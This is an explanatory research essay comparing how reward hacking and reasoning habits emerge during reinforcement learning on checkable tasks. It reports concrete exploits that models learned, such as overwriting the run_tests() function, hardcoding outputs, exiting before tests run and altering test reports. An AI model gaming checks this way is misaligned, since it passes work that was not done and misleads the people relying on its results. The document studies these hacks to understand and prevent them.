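# Do sudden reward hacking and sudden reasoning gains come from the same learning dynamic?

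## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and the question

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but hasn't been trained specifically to answer questions. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning to change the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, the scoring can be automatic, because a computer can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against tests.

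Training of this kind sometimes changes a model abruptly. In some runs, models have begun, within a few dozen steps, to cheat the automatic check instead of solving the task. In others, their reasoning has suddenly improved. The best-known example is the self-correction that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its model R1-Zero. The question is whether both changes happen the same way, with a rare behaviour appearing by chance, earning reward and becoming more frequent until it dominates. If so, the reward curve may rise in much the same way in both cases, and anyone watching the run would need other evidence to tell them apart.

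### From a prompt to a changed probability

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. Developers had commonly trained a second neural network, a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a simple function that gave a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. For a school mathematics problem, the function extracted the final number from the model's solution and compared it with the answer key. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists running code as another such check, in which an interpreter executes the model's program, often against unit tests, and returns pass or fail.

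A training step starts from a prompt. The model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, which differ from one another because sampling is random, and the check assigns each a reward. What happens next depends on the algorithm. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). GRPO scores each rollout against the others from the same prompt. The score is the rollout's advantage:

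A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group, and std is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage leads the update to raise the probability of the tokens in that rollout, and a negative one to lower it. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update reinforces irrelevant remarks and harmless mistakes in a passing answer along with the decisive step. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing a probability, and a penalty term keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

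If one of eight rollouts passes, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.33. The passing rollout therefore has an advantage of about 2.65, and each of the seven failures about −0.38. Mroueh gives the general form, in which a pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and a fail −√(p/(1−p)) when a share p of the answers passes. Rarer successes are therefore reinforced more strongly. If seven of the eight rollouts pass, each pass has an advantage of only 0.38 and the one failure −2.65.

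If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) notes that this weakens the training signal on tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. A behaviour that would earn reward gets no direct reinforcement until it appears in a rollout.

### The same number for a solution and a cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high training reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. Wu and Tang (2026) deliberately created a clear case of it in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems, with a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and a further 3 for passing all the unit tests. The tests ran through a function, run_tests(), which the model's output could overwrite, although no prompt suggested this. The model could therefore earn the full 3.5 either by solving the problem or by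 replacing the tests with a few print statements that checked nothing. After 200 training steps, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, hacked in 99.9% of its answers to test problems. With the loophole closed, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for the same model trained without write access to run_tests().

If all eight rollouts compile and one of them collects the extra 3 points, its advantage is again 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward. The advantage depends only on the rewards in the group, so it is the same whether the rollout contains a correct algorithm or a gutted run_tests(). If the group contains one rollout of each kind, both get 1.73.

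*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes the same observation about rewards for a matching final answer. The objective does not distinguish a correct answer the model derived from one it found by guessing and checking. This follows from the objective's formula, so it needs no experiment. The paper also conjectures that this is why models hack, but that claim still needs a controlled training experiment.

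A hack and a solution with equal rewards and equal advantages can still grow more probable at different rates. The form of GRPO that *RePO* sets out divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so each token of a short hack gets a stronger push than each token of a long solution. The clipping rule and the penalty term also depend on how probable the text already was.

A model can also hack its reward without tampering with anything. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems in which a loophole accepted any program that passed the few examples printed in the prompt. In one answer they show, to a grid-colouring problem, the program returns a stored number for each of three grid sizes and zero for every other size.

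### R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models, and the simpler one, R1-Zero, matters more for this question. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage of fine-tuning on worked solutions, a practice now called zero-RL. At each step the model answered 32 questions 16 times each, and GRPO updated it based on the rewards those answers received. Fixed rules determined the rewards. On mathematics problems, the model received 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if not, plus a separate reward for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags. DeepSeek chose rules over a learned reward model because it had found learned ones open to reward hacking in large-scale training, although the run_tests() case shows that rules can be exploited too.

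R1-Zero was never shown how to check its work, but its answers grew longer and came to include verification and fresh starts. DeepSeek calls one instance the "aha moment." Partway through training, the model was solving an equation with nested square roots when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began the derivation again. The paper uses the same name for a sudden rise in the use of the word "wait" late in the run. Neither the transcript nor the word count establishes that the self-correction earned the reward.

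### Words for the course of a sudden change

A behaviour's rate at a given training step is the share of rollouts that contain it. The starting rate is the behaviour's probability before reinforcement learning begins, which researchers estimate by sampling. Deng and colleagues, for example, drew 1,024 answers per prompt for their test-overwriting problems. The plateau is the stretch of training in which the behaviour's rate, or the reward, barely changes.

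Discovery is the first time the model samples a behaviour that earns more reward than its comparison group. A behaviour can be common before it meets this condition. In the first ten or so steps of Wu and Tang's runs, a large share of rollouts already rewrote the tests, but this gained nothing because most of the rewritten tests contained checks that the model's own code failed. When a behaviour that would earn more reward is rare, discovery depends partly on how many answers the model samples. A hack with a starting rate of one in a thousand has about a 23% chance of appearing in a step of 256 rollouts and about a 64% chance in a step of 1,024. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that hacking took over earlier when they raised the number of rollouts per prompt.

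Amplification is the rise in a behaviour's probability once the update has begun to reinforce rollouts that contain it. It can be self-reinforcing, since a more probable behaviour appears in more rollouts and so receives more reinforcement. Onset is the training step at which the behaviour passes a stated share of rollouts. Deng and colleagues set this threshold at half, and the same threshold applies below unless a study uses another. Their count of hacks includes failed attempts, so the measured onset can come somewhat before the onset of the rewarded behaviour.

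### Three versions of the claim

"The same learning dynamic" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much they assert.

In the first version, the same update rule produces both changes. Under GRPO this is close to true by construction. A run would count against it if two rollouts from one group had equal rewards but received different advantages because of how they earned them. Wu and Tang created this difference deliberately, as a remedy. They broke what they call the "reward symmetry" between hacking and honest solving by discounting the reward of rollouts for which the model's internal activations suggested shortcut-taking. Ordinary GRPO has no such discount. The first version holds slightly less exactly under PPO, which computes advantages with the help of a second network that estimates future reward from the text so far. Those estimates could differ between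 a hack and a solution. Even where the first version holds exactly, it explains little, because the same rule also governs formatting habits and every other behaviour that the training changes, whether suddenly or slowly.

According to the second version, both changes follow the same course of plateau, discovery and self-reinforcing growth. According to the third, reinforcement learning only amplifies, in both cases, what the model could already do. These are empirical claims, and either can be false while the other is true. A habit already present in a tenth of the base model's answers might become steadily more common from the first step, which would be amplification without a plateau. Training might also assemble a new behaviour from parts during a long plateau and then make it common within a few steps, which would fit the second version but be more than amplification.

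A reasoning behaviour that rises steadily from the start, while hacks in comparable runs stay flat and then jump, would count against the second version. DeepSeek's own data hint at this, since the total for ten reflective words grew gradually even though "wait" alone rose late and in spikes. Changes during the plateau would also be evidence against it, because if a plateau is only a wait for a lucky sample, nothing relevant to the behaviour should change before discovery. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports such changes before a hack takes hold. The model's assessment of whether its own answers were correct crossed a threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, its recognition of the proxy (what the reward measures, as opposed to the real goal) at about step 47, and its reasoning about the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began only at about step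 164. These results weaken the idea that the plateau is only a wait, but they do not yet show that hacking differs from reasoning, because a gain in reasoning might have a similar build-up, which only a comparison of the two would settle.

The third version is trivial if "could already do" means "with a probability above zero", because a language model gives some positive probability to practically any string of text. Mroueh's proof that GRPO raises the probability of success assumes only a positive starting probability, so it would cover a success rate of one in a trillion, even though no training run would ever sample a success at that rate. The useful claim is that the starting rate was high enough for ordinary sampling to find the behaviour. This claim would be false if a behaviour missing from a very large sample of the base model's answers became common through reinforcement learning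 alone.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, ran something close to this test for the word "wait". They examined 18 zero-RL models whose base models hardly ever wrote it. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the 18, so reinforcement learning did not invent the marker in those models. The exception was a model trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model had produced "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, while the trained model used it 0.29 times per thousand, more than a hundredfold increase, mostly to open real self-corrections. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent, since the base model's pretraining had included a raised share of reasoning and synthetic data. They may be right, but a single occurrence is thin evidence of latency, and a few more cases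 like this one would weaken the case for the third version. The other 17 models also made large gains in accuracy without using "wait" more, so the word's frequency is not a reliable measure of reasoning gains. In an appendix, DeepSeek takes a view close to the third version, that pretraining supplies plausible candidate solutions and reinforcement learning picks out the good ones.

The nearest equivalent for hacks comes from *Countdown-Code* (2026), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed every hacking example from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, while the true reward, which counts only real solutions, settled at about 0.78. The hack that spread in the unfiltered run therefore depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. This result covers only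 one model and one loophole, and it doesn't show whether the filtered model was unable to produce the hack or just never sampled it during training.

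## How abrupt the two kinds of change are

Training curves only partly support the impression that reward hacking and reasoning gains both arrive suddenly. That impression is much of the reason for thinking they share a learning dynamic. Some hacks take over within a hundred steps, while others hardly spread. Most of the reasoning habits that researchers have tracked increase slowly.

### The reasoning curves

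DeepSeek's case for sudden reflection is based on word counts. Three experts listed ten words that tend to mark reflection, including "wait", "however", "mistake" and "verify", and DeepSeek counted them in R1-Zero's answers over a run of 10,400 steps. The combined count rose gradually to between five and seven times its initial level. But "wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and had large spikes in use after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* takes this as a sign that particular forms of reflection appear at particular stages of training.

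The spikes in "wait", the most famous jump in reasoning, coincide with a change the developers made by hand, which is another possible cause. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it attributes a jump in both accuracy and answer length at that step to the new limit. It does not connect the limit with "wait", but a longer answer has more room for any word, so the count could rise even if the model checked itself no more often per page. The ten-word total is a somewhat more reliable measure, although longer answers inflate it too.

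Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, offer a better candidate. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on mathematics and reasoning problems, rewarding only final answers that matched the reference. Around step 680, three measures began rising faster: the training reward, the average length of an answer, and the average length of correct answers that contained a reflective phrase such as "recheck" or "alternatively". Hu and colleagues call such a sudden rise a "step moment". They also found more pronounced reflection in outputs from after step 680 than in earlier ones. The rise in reward makes this stronger evidence than a word count alone, but two of the three measures track length, and none tracks the share of answers that reflect. The accuracy of their 7-billion-parameter model mostly rose steadily, while its answer length grew more dramatically.

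Accuracy and answer length also rose steadily for most models in the widest comparison, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study applied GRPO to ten base models from several families, using about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems for each. Because keywords track reflection only weakly, the researchers had GPT-4o label four habits in the answers: verification, backtracking, enumerating cases and setting subgoals. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from nearly 0% of answers to about 50%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which had these habits from the start, the rates barely changed, yet its average score on six benchmarks still rose from 40.3 to 55.2.

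*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper from 2026, groups R1-Zero's "aha moments" with learning curves that stay flat and then jump, but R1-Zero's data only weakly support this. A clearer example is a jump after about 450 steps of training on synthetic programs, which shows that problem-solving can improve abruptly in at least some settings.

### The hacking curves

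Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda produced one of the clearest cases of reward hacking taking over quickly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode problems, and left open the same run_tests() loophole as Wu and Tang. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In the runs without any countermeasure, it learned to exploit the loophole after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. On a separate evaluation set, about 79% of the trained model's answers passed only the tests that the model had written itself. Another 14% solved the problem but defined the test function anyway. When the researchers closed the loophole during training, the hacking rate stayed at about zero.

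The onset of such a takeover varies considerably, even between repeats of one experiment. Deng and colleagues used nearly the same set-up to train Qwen3-4B ten times under each of eight recipes, which differed in learning rate, number of rollouts and order of problems. They used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five from the same recipe. The prediction missed by 24% on average, and by 45% for a recipe that put the most hackable problems last. For a recipe with less than half the usual learning rate, the error was zero, probably because hacking never reached half of the rollouts. The researchers record the final step as the onset of such runs.

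The best-known case is from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), which reported that models that learned to hack in the company's production coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. The researchers had helped the models find the hacks by describing them beforehand, either in the prompt or in synthetic training documents. Anthropic has not released the environments or the full details of its training, so the pace of hacking there is hard to compare with the pace in open experiments.

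Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute therefore rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They left three loopholes in a set of competitive programming problems. A program could exit before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or alter the test report. When the prompt described these hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. When only synthetic documents had described the hacks, two Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, and two GPT-OSS models did not in either. In a number of long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero and the hacking stopped, and the model later learned to hack again. This pattern does not fit a single sweep from rare to dominant, and Golechha and colleagues have no explanation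 for it.

The runs in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* are at the slow end of the range. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and trained Qwen3 models on them, chiefly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The group tried single and repeated attempts at each problem, different mixes of exploits and different training settings, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. EleutherAI measured hacking by the gap between the reward from an exploitable checker and the reward from a secure one. In the run it plots, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Some of that growth came from honest attempts with bugs, which passed because the exploitable checker tested too little.

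EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily carry a tendency to hack from one problem to another. It fine-tuned models on examples of some exploits and tested them on others. Without a prompt to look for exploits, GPT-OSS-20B used exploits it hadn't been trained on in about 25% of cases, and Qwen3-32B in fewer than 5%. But the model that hacked readily on LeetCode was also a Qwen3, and GPT-OSS was the one that failed to learn in the British runs with synthetic documents. The number of loopholes may matter more than the model family. On LeetCode one trick worked on every problem, so each rewarded hack reinforced a behavior that would work on the next problem too. In EleutherAI's environment most exploits worked only against their own checker, so learning to hack one problem was little help on another. This is a conjecture, since none of these experiments varied the number of loopholes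 while holding the rest fixed.

### How steady growth can look sudden

Even where a curve does shoot up, the learning behind it may have been steady. Frequency is a poor scale for progress near its two ends, because it cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Log-odds have no such limits. If a behaviour appears in a share p of rollouts, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a behaviour starts at 0.1% and every training step adds 0.1 to its log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.105:

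ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) = ln(0.001 / 0.999) + 0.1t

| Step t | Log-odds | Share of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| 20 | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| 40 | −2.9 | 5.2% |
| 60 | −0.9 | 29% |
| 80 | 1.1 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 96% |

The first forty steps add about five percentage points and the next forty add seventy, although nothing special happens at step 40. With this growth rate, the climb from 10% to 90% always takes 44 steps, and the starting rate affects only how long the behaviour takes to reach 10%. A behaviour that starts in one in a million rollouts needs 138 steps to reach half of them, and its curve looks like a long plateau with a jump at the end. One that starts at 10% needs 22 steps and shows almost no plateau. A rare hack can therefore seem to spread abruptly and a common reflective word gradually, even when both grow at the same rate.

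Steady growth in log-odds could also produce a takeover as fast as the one on LeetCode. The log-odds would need to rise by only 0.07 to 0.09 per step to go from 0.09% to half of the rollouts in 80 to 100 steps. Real growth may be less even. In the simulator Deng and colleagues fitted to their runs, updates also act on log-odds, but their size depends on which rollouts the model happens to sample.

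Measured rates can show the same effect. For *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of exploits and measured how often it exploited coding problems at successive checkpoints. The rate was 0.45% at checkpoint 15, 1.1% at 25, 6.6% at 44 and 35% at 76. In percentages, the rate appears to take off somewhere after checkpoint 25. In log-odds, the values are −5.4, −4.5, −2.6 and −0.6, a fairly even climb that had, if anything, begun to slow by the end. The comparison shows how much of an apparent take-off can come from the scale of the plot. It has no bearing on how a model discovers a hack during reinforcement learning, because this was supervised training on ready-made exploits.

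The onset step also depends on the threshold used to define it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies models that learn to fool a language model acting as judge, dates exploitation from a rise of five percentage points sustained for two consecutive evaluations. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* uses a hack rate of 25%, and Deng and colleagues use half of the rollouts. On the curve in the table, these criteria would put the onset at about steps 40, 59 and 70 respectively. For a reward based on lists of grading criteria, *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies twelve pairs of thresholds to two smoothed signals and takes the step that comes up most often. That makes the onset step reproducible, but it doesn't show how steep the change was. Even a behaviour that climbed in a straight line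 from 10% to 90% over 1,000 steps would have an onset at step 500 under the 50% criterion.

Some metrics can jump even when the underlying behavior changes gradually. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* counts an answer as a hack if it earns at least 0.8 from the flawed reward and less than 0.1 from the true one. If many answers with a true reward below 0.1 drifted from 0.75 to 0.85 on the flawed reward, the hack rate would jump. Grading only final answers can also make gradual gains in reasoning look sudden. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each one right independently, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. If its accuracy per step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of a correct answer rises from 11% to 60%.

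The time axis can also mislead because a "step" is not a standard unit. The following table converts steps into rollouts. Its last row comes from a test in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* in which the judge was built to accept any unboxed answer. The model began to exploit this flaw at step 150.

| Run | Change | Step | Rollouts per step | Rollouts by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Spikes in "wait" | 8,000 | 512 | 4.1 million |
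| Hu and colleagues | "Step moment" | 680 | 8,192 | 5.6 million |
| Wong, Engels and Nanda | Overwriting tests | 80–100 | 256 | 20,000–26,000 |
| *Which Loopholes Get Found?* | Unboxed answers | 150 | 256 | 38,000 |

Measured in steps, the change in Open-Reasoner-Zero came about twelve times earlier than the one in R1-Zero, but measured in rollouts it came later. Both hacks took over, or began to, after less than a hundredth as many rollouts as either change in reasoning. The models and tasks differ too much for the exact ratio to be meaningful, but the choice of units alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The length of a plot also affects how abrupt a change looks. A rise that takes 44 steps fills about a fifth of a 200-step plot, but it would fill less than half a percent of R1-Zero's plot and look vertical. The period in which R1-Zero used "wait" only occasionally lasted 3,000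 steps, fifteen times the length of the whole LeetCode run.

Averaging can make gradual change look sudden or sudden change look gradual. Reporting the example above as two fifty-step averages, about 3% and 60%, would make steady growth look like a leap. Averages over runs or problems tend to have the opposite effect. Ten runs that each jump at a different step have a mean that rises smoothly. The onset at step 164 in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* comes from a curve averaged over runs, so it doesn't show how steep any single run was. R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% on the easier problems of a standard mathematics set, while its score on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90% over the course of training. A smooth average over problems of such mixed difficulty, like most of those from Zeng and colleagues, could hide sudden gains on individual problems.

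### Jumps between agents of different sizes

Reward hacking can also increase abruptly between models of different sizes, rather than during the training of one model. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control simulated traffic, set restrictions in a simulated epidemic, manage blood glucose and play an Atari game. These agents were small neural networks, not language models. The researchers gave them nine flawed reward functions and varied the size of the networks by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped sharply beyond a certain size, which the researchers called a phase transition. In one traffic simulation, for example, the flawed reward was average speed and the real goal was a short commute. Smaller agents let their cars merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped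 the cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast and left the passengers stuck.

The horizontal axis in these plots is network size, and each point is a separate agent with its own training run. One agent's samples cannot affect another agent's behaviour, so the jump cannot come from a rewarded behaviour reinforcing itself. A large agent may have adopted its hack gradually during its own training. Pan and colleagues varied the amount of training only in a side check on the Atari game, where the true reward at first rose along with the flawed one and then fell. Their main result bears on which agents can find and carry out a hack, not on how quickly a given agent adopts it.

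### How much abruptness there is to explain

A single, widely usable loophole can take over quickly. On LeetCode, hacking went from under 0.1% of answers to about 79% within 200 steps, which is fast under any choice of threshold or plot. None of the reasoning habits measured here provides an equally clear case. The "wait" spikes coincide with a new length limit, the "step moment" is a change in reward and length whose cause Hu and colleagues had yet to establish, and the broad comparisons are mostly smooth. Sudden change is common in one kind of hacking experiment, absent from another, and occasional in reasoning, so the curves do not show a general pattern of suddenness in both that a theory would need to explain.

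An explanation of these changes has to cover why some behaviours gain log-odds so much faster than others, and whether that growth speeds up. If a behaviour's log-odds rise in a straight line, steady reinforcement accounts for the apparent jump, and only the starting rate and the slope are left to explain. If the line bends upwards, something in the learning itself has accelerated. Researchers can plot this curve for hacks from the labelled rollouts they already collect. The best-known reasoning jumps are in R1-Zero's word counts and Open-Reasoner-Zero's answer lengths, which cannot be converted to log-odds, so researchers cannot yet use them to tell whether the two kinds of change follow the same course.

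## How often each behaviour occurs before training

The claim that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model could already do depends on how often reflection and hacks appear in the model's answers before this training. There is more evidence for reflection, which several groups have found in base models and even partway through pretraining. For hacks, researchers have mostly had to introduce the behaviour themselves or estimate rates too low to measure by counting examples.

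### Reflection in base models

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero started from, 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's prompt format. The base model already reflected in some of its answers. In one, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows. Nearly all the base models they examined, including Qwen2.5 and Llama models, showed some self-reflection.

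This shows that reflection was present before training, but is less informative about how often it occurred. Liu and colleagues marked a question as showing reflection if at least one of eight answers did. If 5% of answers contain reflection, that rule marks about a third of the questions. They cross-checked a keyword search against GPT-4o-mini's judgements and left "wait" out of the keywords because it produced too many false positives. They also found reflection more often in R1-Zero than in its base model, as expected if training amplifies existing behaviour.

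In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that a pretrained Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters reflected in 0.6% of cases on a standard set of mathematics problems. At that rate, a training step of 256 rollouts would still contain one or two examples on average. To test whether the model was unable to reflect or just rarely did, they took answers from a version fine-tuned on a reasoning model's outputs, cut them off just before a "wait", and had the pretrained model continue them. It then reflected in 18.6% of cases. Some of that rise may be imitation, since the borrowed text was in the style of a model that often uses "wait".

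Zhu and colleagues also examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers a network computes at each token. They compared the hidden state just before a "wait" with the hidden state at an identical token, such as a full stop, that no reflection followed. The two groups separated clearly in both the pretrained and fine-tuned models. Adding the average difference between the groups to the hidden states made the models reflect more, and subtracting it made them reflect less, so the separation was not only due to differences in the surrounding text. The pretrained model therefore already had an internal mechanism for reflection but hardly ever used it. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about arithmetic, that RLVR improves behaviour by changing the output distribution and not the internal representation of reasoning errors.

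*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) traced the ability back to pretraining. The researchers tested 40 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of OLMo-2 models. Each prompt contained reasoning with a mistake, followed by "Wait,", and the test was whether the model still reached the right answer. At least one case of reflection appeared in 231 of 240 combinations of checkpoint and dataset when the researchers had planted the mistakes, and in 154 when the mistakes were the model's own from earlier. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76.

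One case per dataset is a low threshold, and the accuracy figure counts every correct answer, including those that never mention the mistake. The prompt also supplies the "Wait,", so the results show only that a partly trained model can sometimes use a prompt to reconsider. They don't show how often it would reconsider unprompted, which is the rate that matters for reinforcement learning.

### Where "wait" comes from

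Kou and colleagues tracked how often open models wrote "wait" over the course of training. The word stayed nearly absent in all but one of their 18 zero-RL runs, which started from nine Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 base models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. In the most striking run, the 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. No similar phrase, such as "hmm" or "hold on", replaced it.

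The gain in accuracy probably overstates the gain in reasoning. The base model behind Open-Reasoner-Zero scores low partly because of the prompt template, so some of the improvement will have come from learning to answer in the expected format. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the popular view that a model gets better at mathematics because it learns to output "wait".

The exception, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, kept using the word under different sampling settings, at rates between 0.14 and 0.37 uses per thousand tokens. The same recipe applied to Qwen3-14B-Base produced a rate of only 0.04, just below the 0.05 threshold Kou and colleagues set for near-absence. So neither the recipe alone nor the model family explains the exception.

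In OLMo-3, a later model in the OLMo line, the arrival of the word is easy to date:

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per thousand tokens |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0.04 |
| After mid-training | 4.03 |
| Finished base model | 4.94 |
| After zero-RL on mathematics | 12.68 |

Mid-training is a shorter stage of training on selected data, after pretraining, that produces the finished base model. For OLMo-3, that data included reasoning traces, the written-out thinking of other models. The word became a hundred times more common during mid-training, and reinforcement learning then increased its frequency by a further factor of about two and a half. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces has much the same effect. Of 14 models whose base models didn't use the word, 13 adopted it after this fine-tuning.

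These comparisons show the stage of training at which "wait" appears, but they don't identify the documents it came from or measure how often a model checks its work. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tend to write "recheck" or "double-check", so a base model that doesn't write "wait" may still reflect. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always make an inherited "wait" more frequent. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base with their own version of GRPO, the word's frequency fell to 0.81 times the base's rate after 400 steps. In another experiment, reinforcement learning eliminated a "wait" that fine-tuning had introduced.

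### Planting a habit and planting a hack

The closest comparison between reasoning and hacking comes from two experiments on the same number game, Countdown. The player combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two small base models on the game with PPO for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B at about 30%. Before training, Qwen had shown four behaviours much more often than Llama: verifying results, backtracking from dead ends, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

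That could have been a coincidence, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown examples that displayed the habits, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or beat Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well, while examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30–35%. So neither extra length nor exposure to correct solutions can explain the improvement. Training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, selected for the habits and rewritten to keep them, also worked.

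After Llama was fine-tuned on all four habits, reinforcement learning made it verify and backtrack more often, but set subgoals and work backwards less often. In this game, at least, a habit had to be present before reinforcement learning could make it more common, but that did not guarantee it would. The evidence comes from two models with 3 billion parameters and a puzzle that rewards trial and error, so it may not apply to tasks where checking is harder.

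*Countdown-Code* turns the same game into a programming task with a loophole. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can rewrite both. The researchers first applied GRPO directly to eight instruction-tuned models, and only two learned to hack. They then followed the common practice of fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, training the remaining models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini.

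o4-mini occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers kept only solutions that passed the test, which is the usual way to clean such data, but a successful cheat passes too. About 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples were hacks, or fewer than 200. After this fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate of nearly zero. Once reinforcement learning began, hacking took off within 100 steps, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B it peaked at 80–90% during training. Not every model was susceptible. Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

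The share of hacks in the examples seems to matter more than their number. In a second experiment, the researchers fixed the dataset at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. At 5%, or 100 hacks, Llama-3.2-3B ended at a hacking rate of about 80%, although almost twice as many hacks in the larger set had not taught it to hack. Hacking also began earlier when the share was higher.

The demonstrations may also have determined which hack took over. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which needed the fine-tuning to start hacking, nearly always disabled the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which hacked without the fine-tuning, left the test alone and changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

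In both experiments, a little fine-tuning introduced a behaviour and reinforcement learning then made it common. This is good evidence that the third version of the claim describes a real effect in both reward hacking and reasoning gains. It is weaker evidence that prior exposure is necessary, because two of the eight models found a hack without demonstrations from the researchers. Similar hacks may have appeared in their earlier training, or the models may have found one through trial and error.

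### What a count of zero rules out

When a behaviour never appears in a sample, its rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing none in n answers is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the usual 95% upper bound, and some values are worth having to hand:

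| Answers sampled, none with the behaviour | Upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 4,096 | 0.07% |

The test-overwriting hack occurred in 0.09% of LeetCode answers before training and became dominant within about 100 steps. A researcher who sampled 1,024 answers before training would have had a 40% chance of seeing no examples of it.

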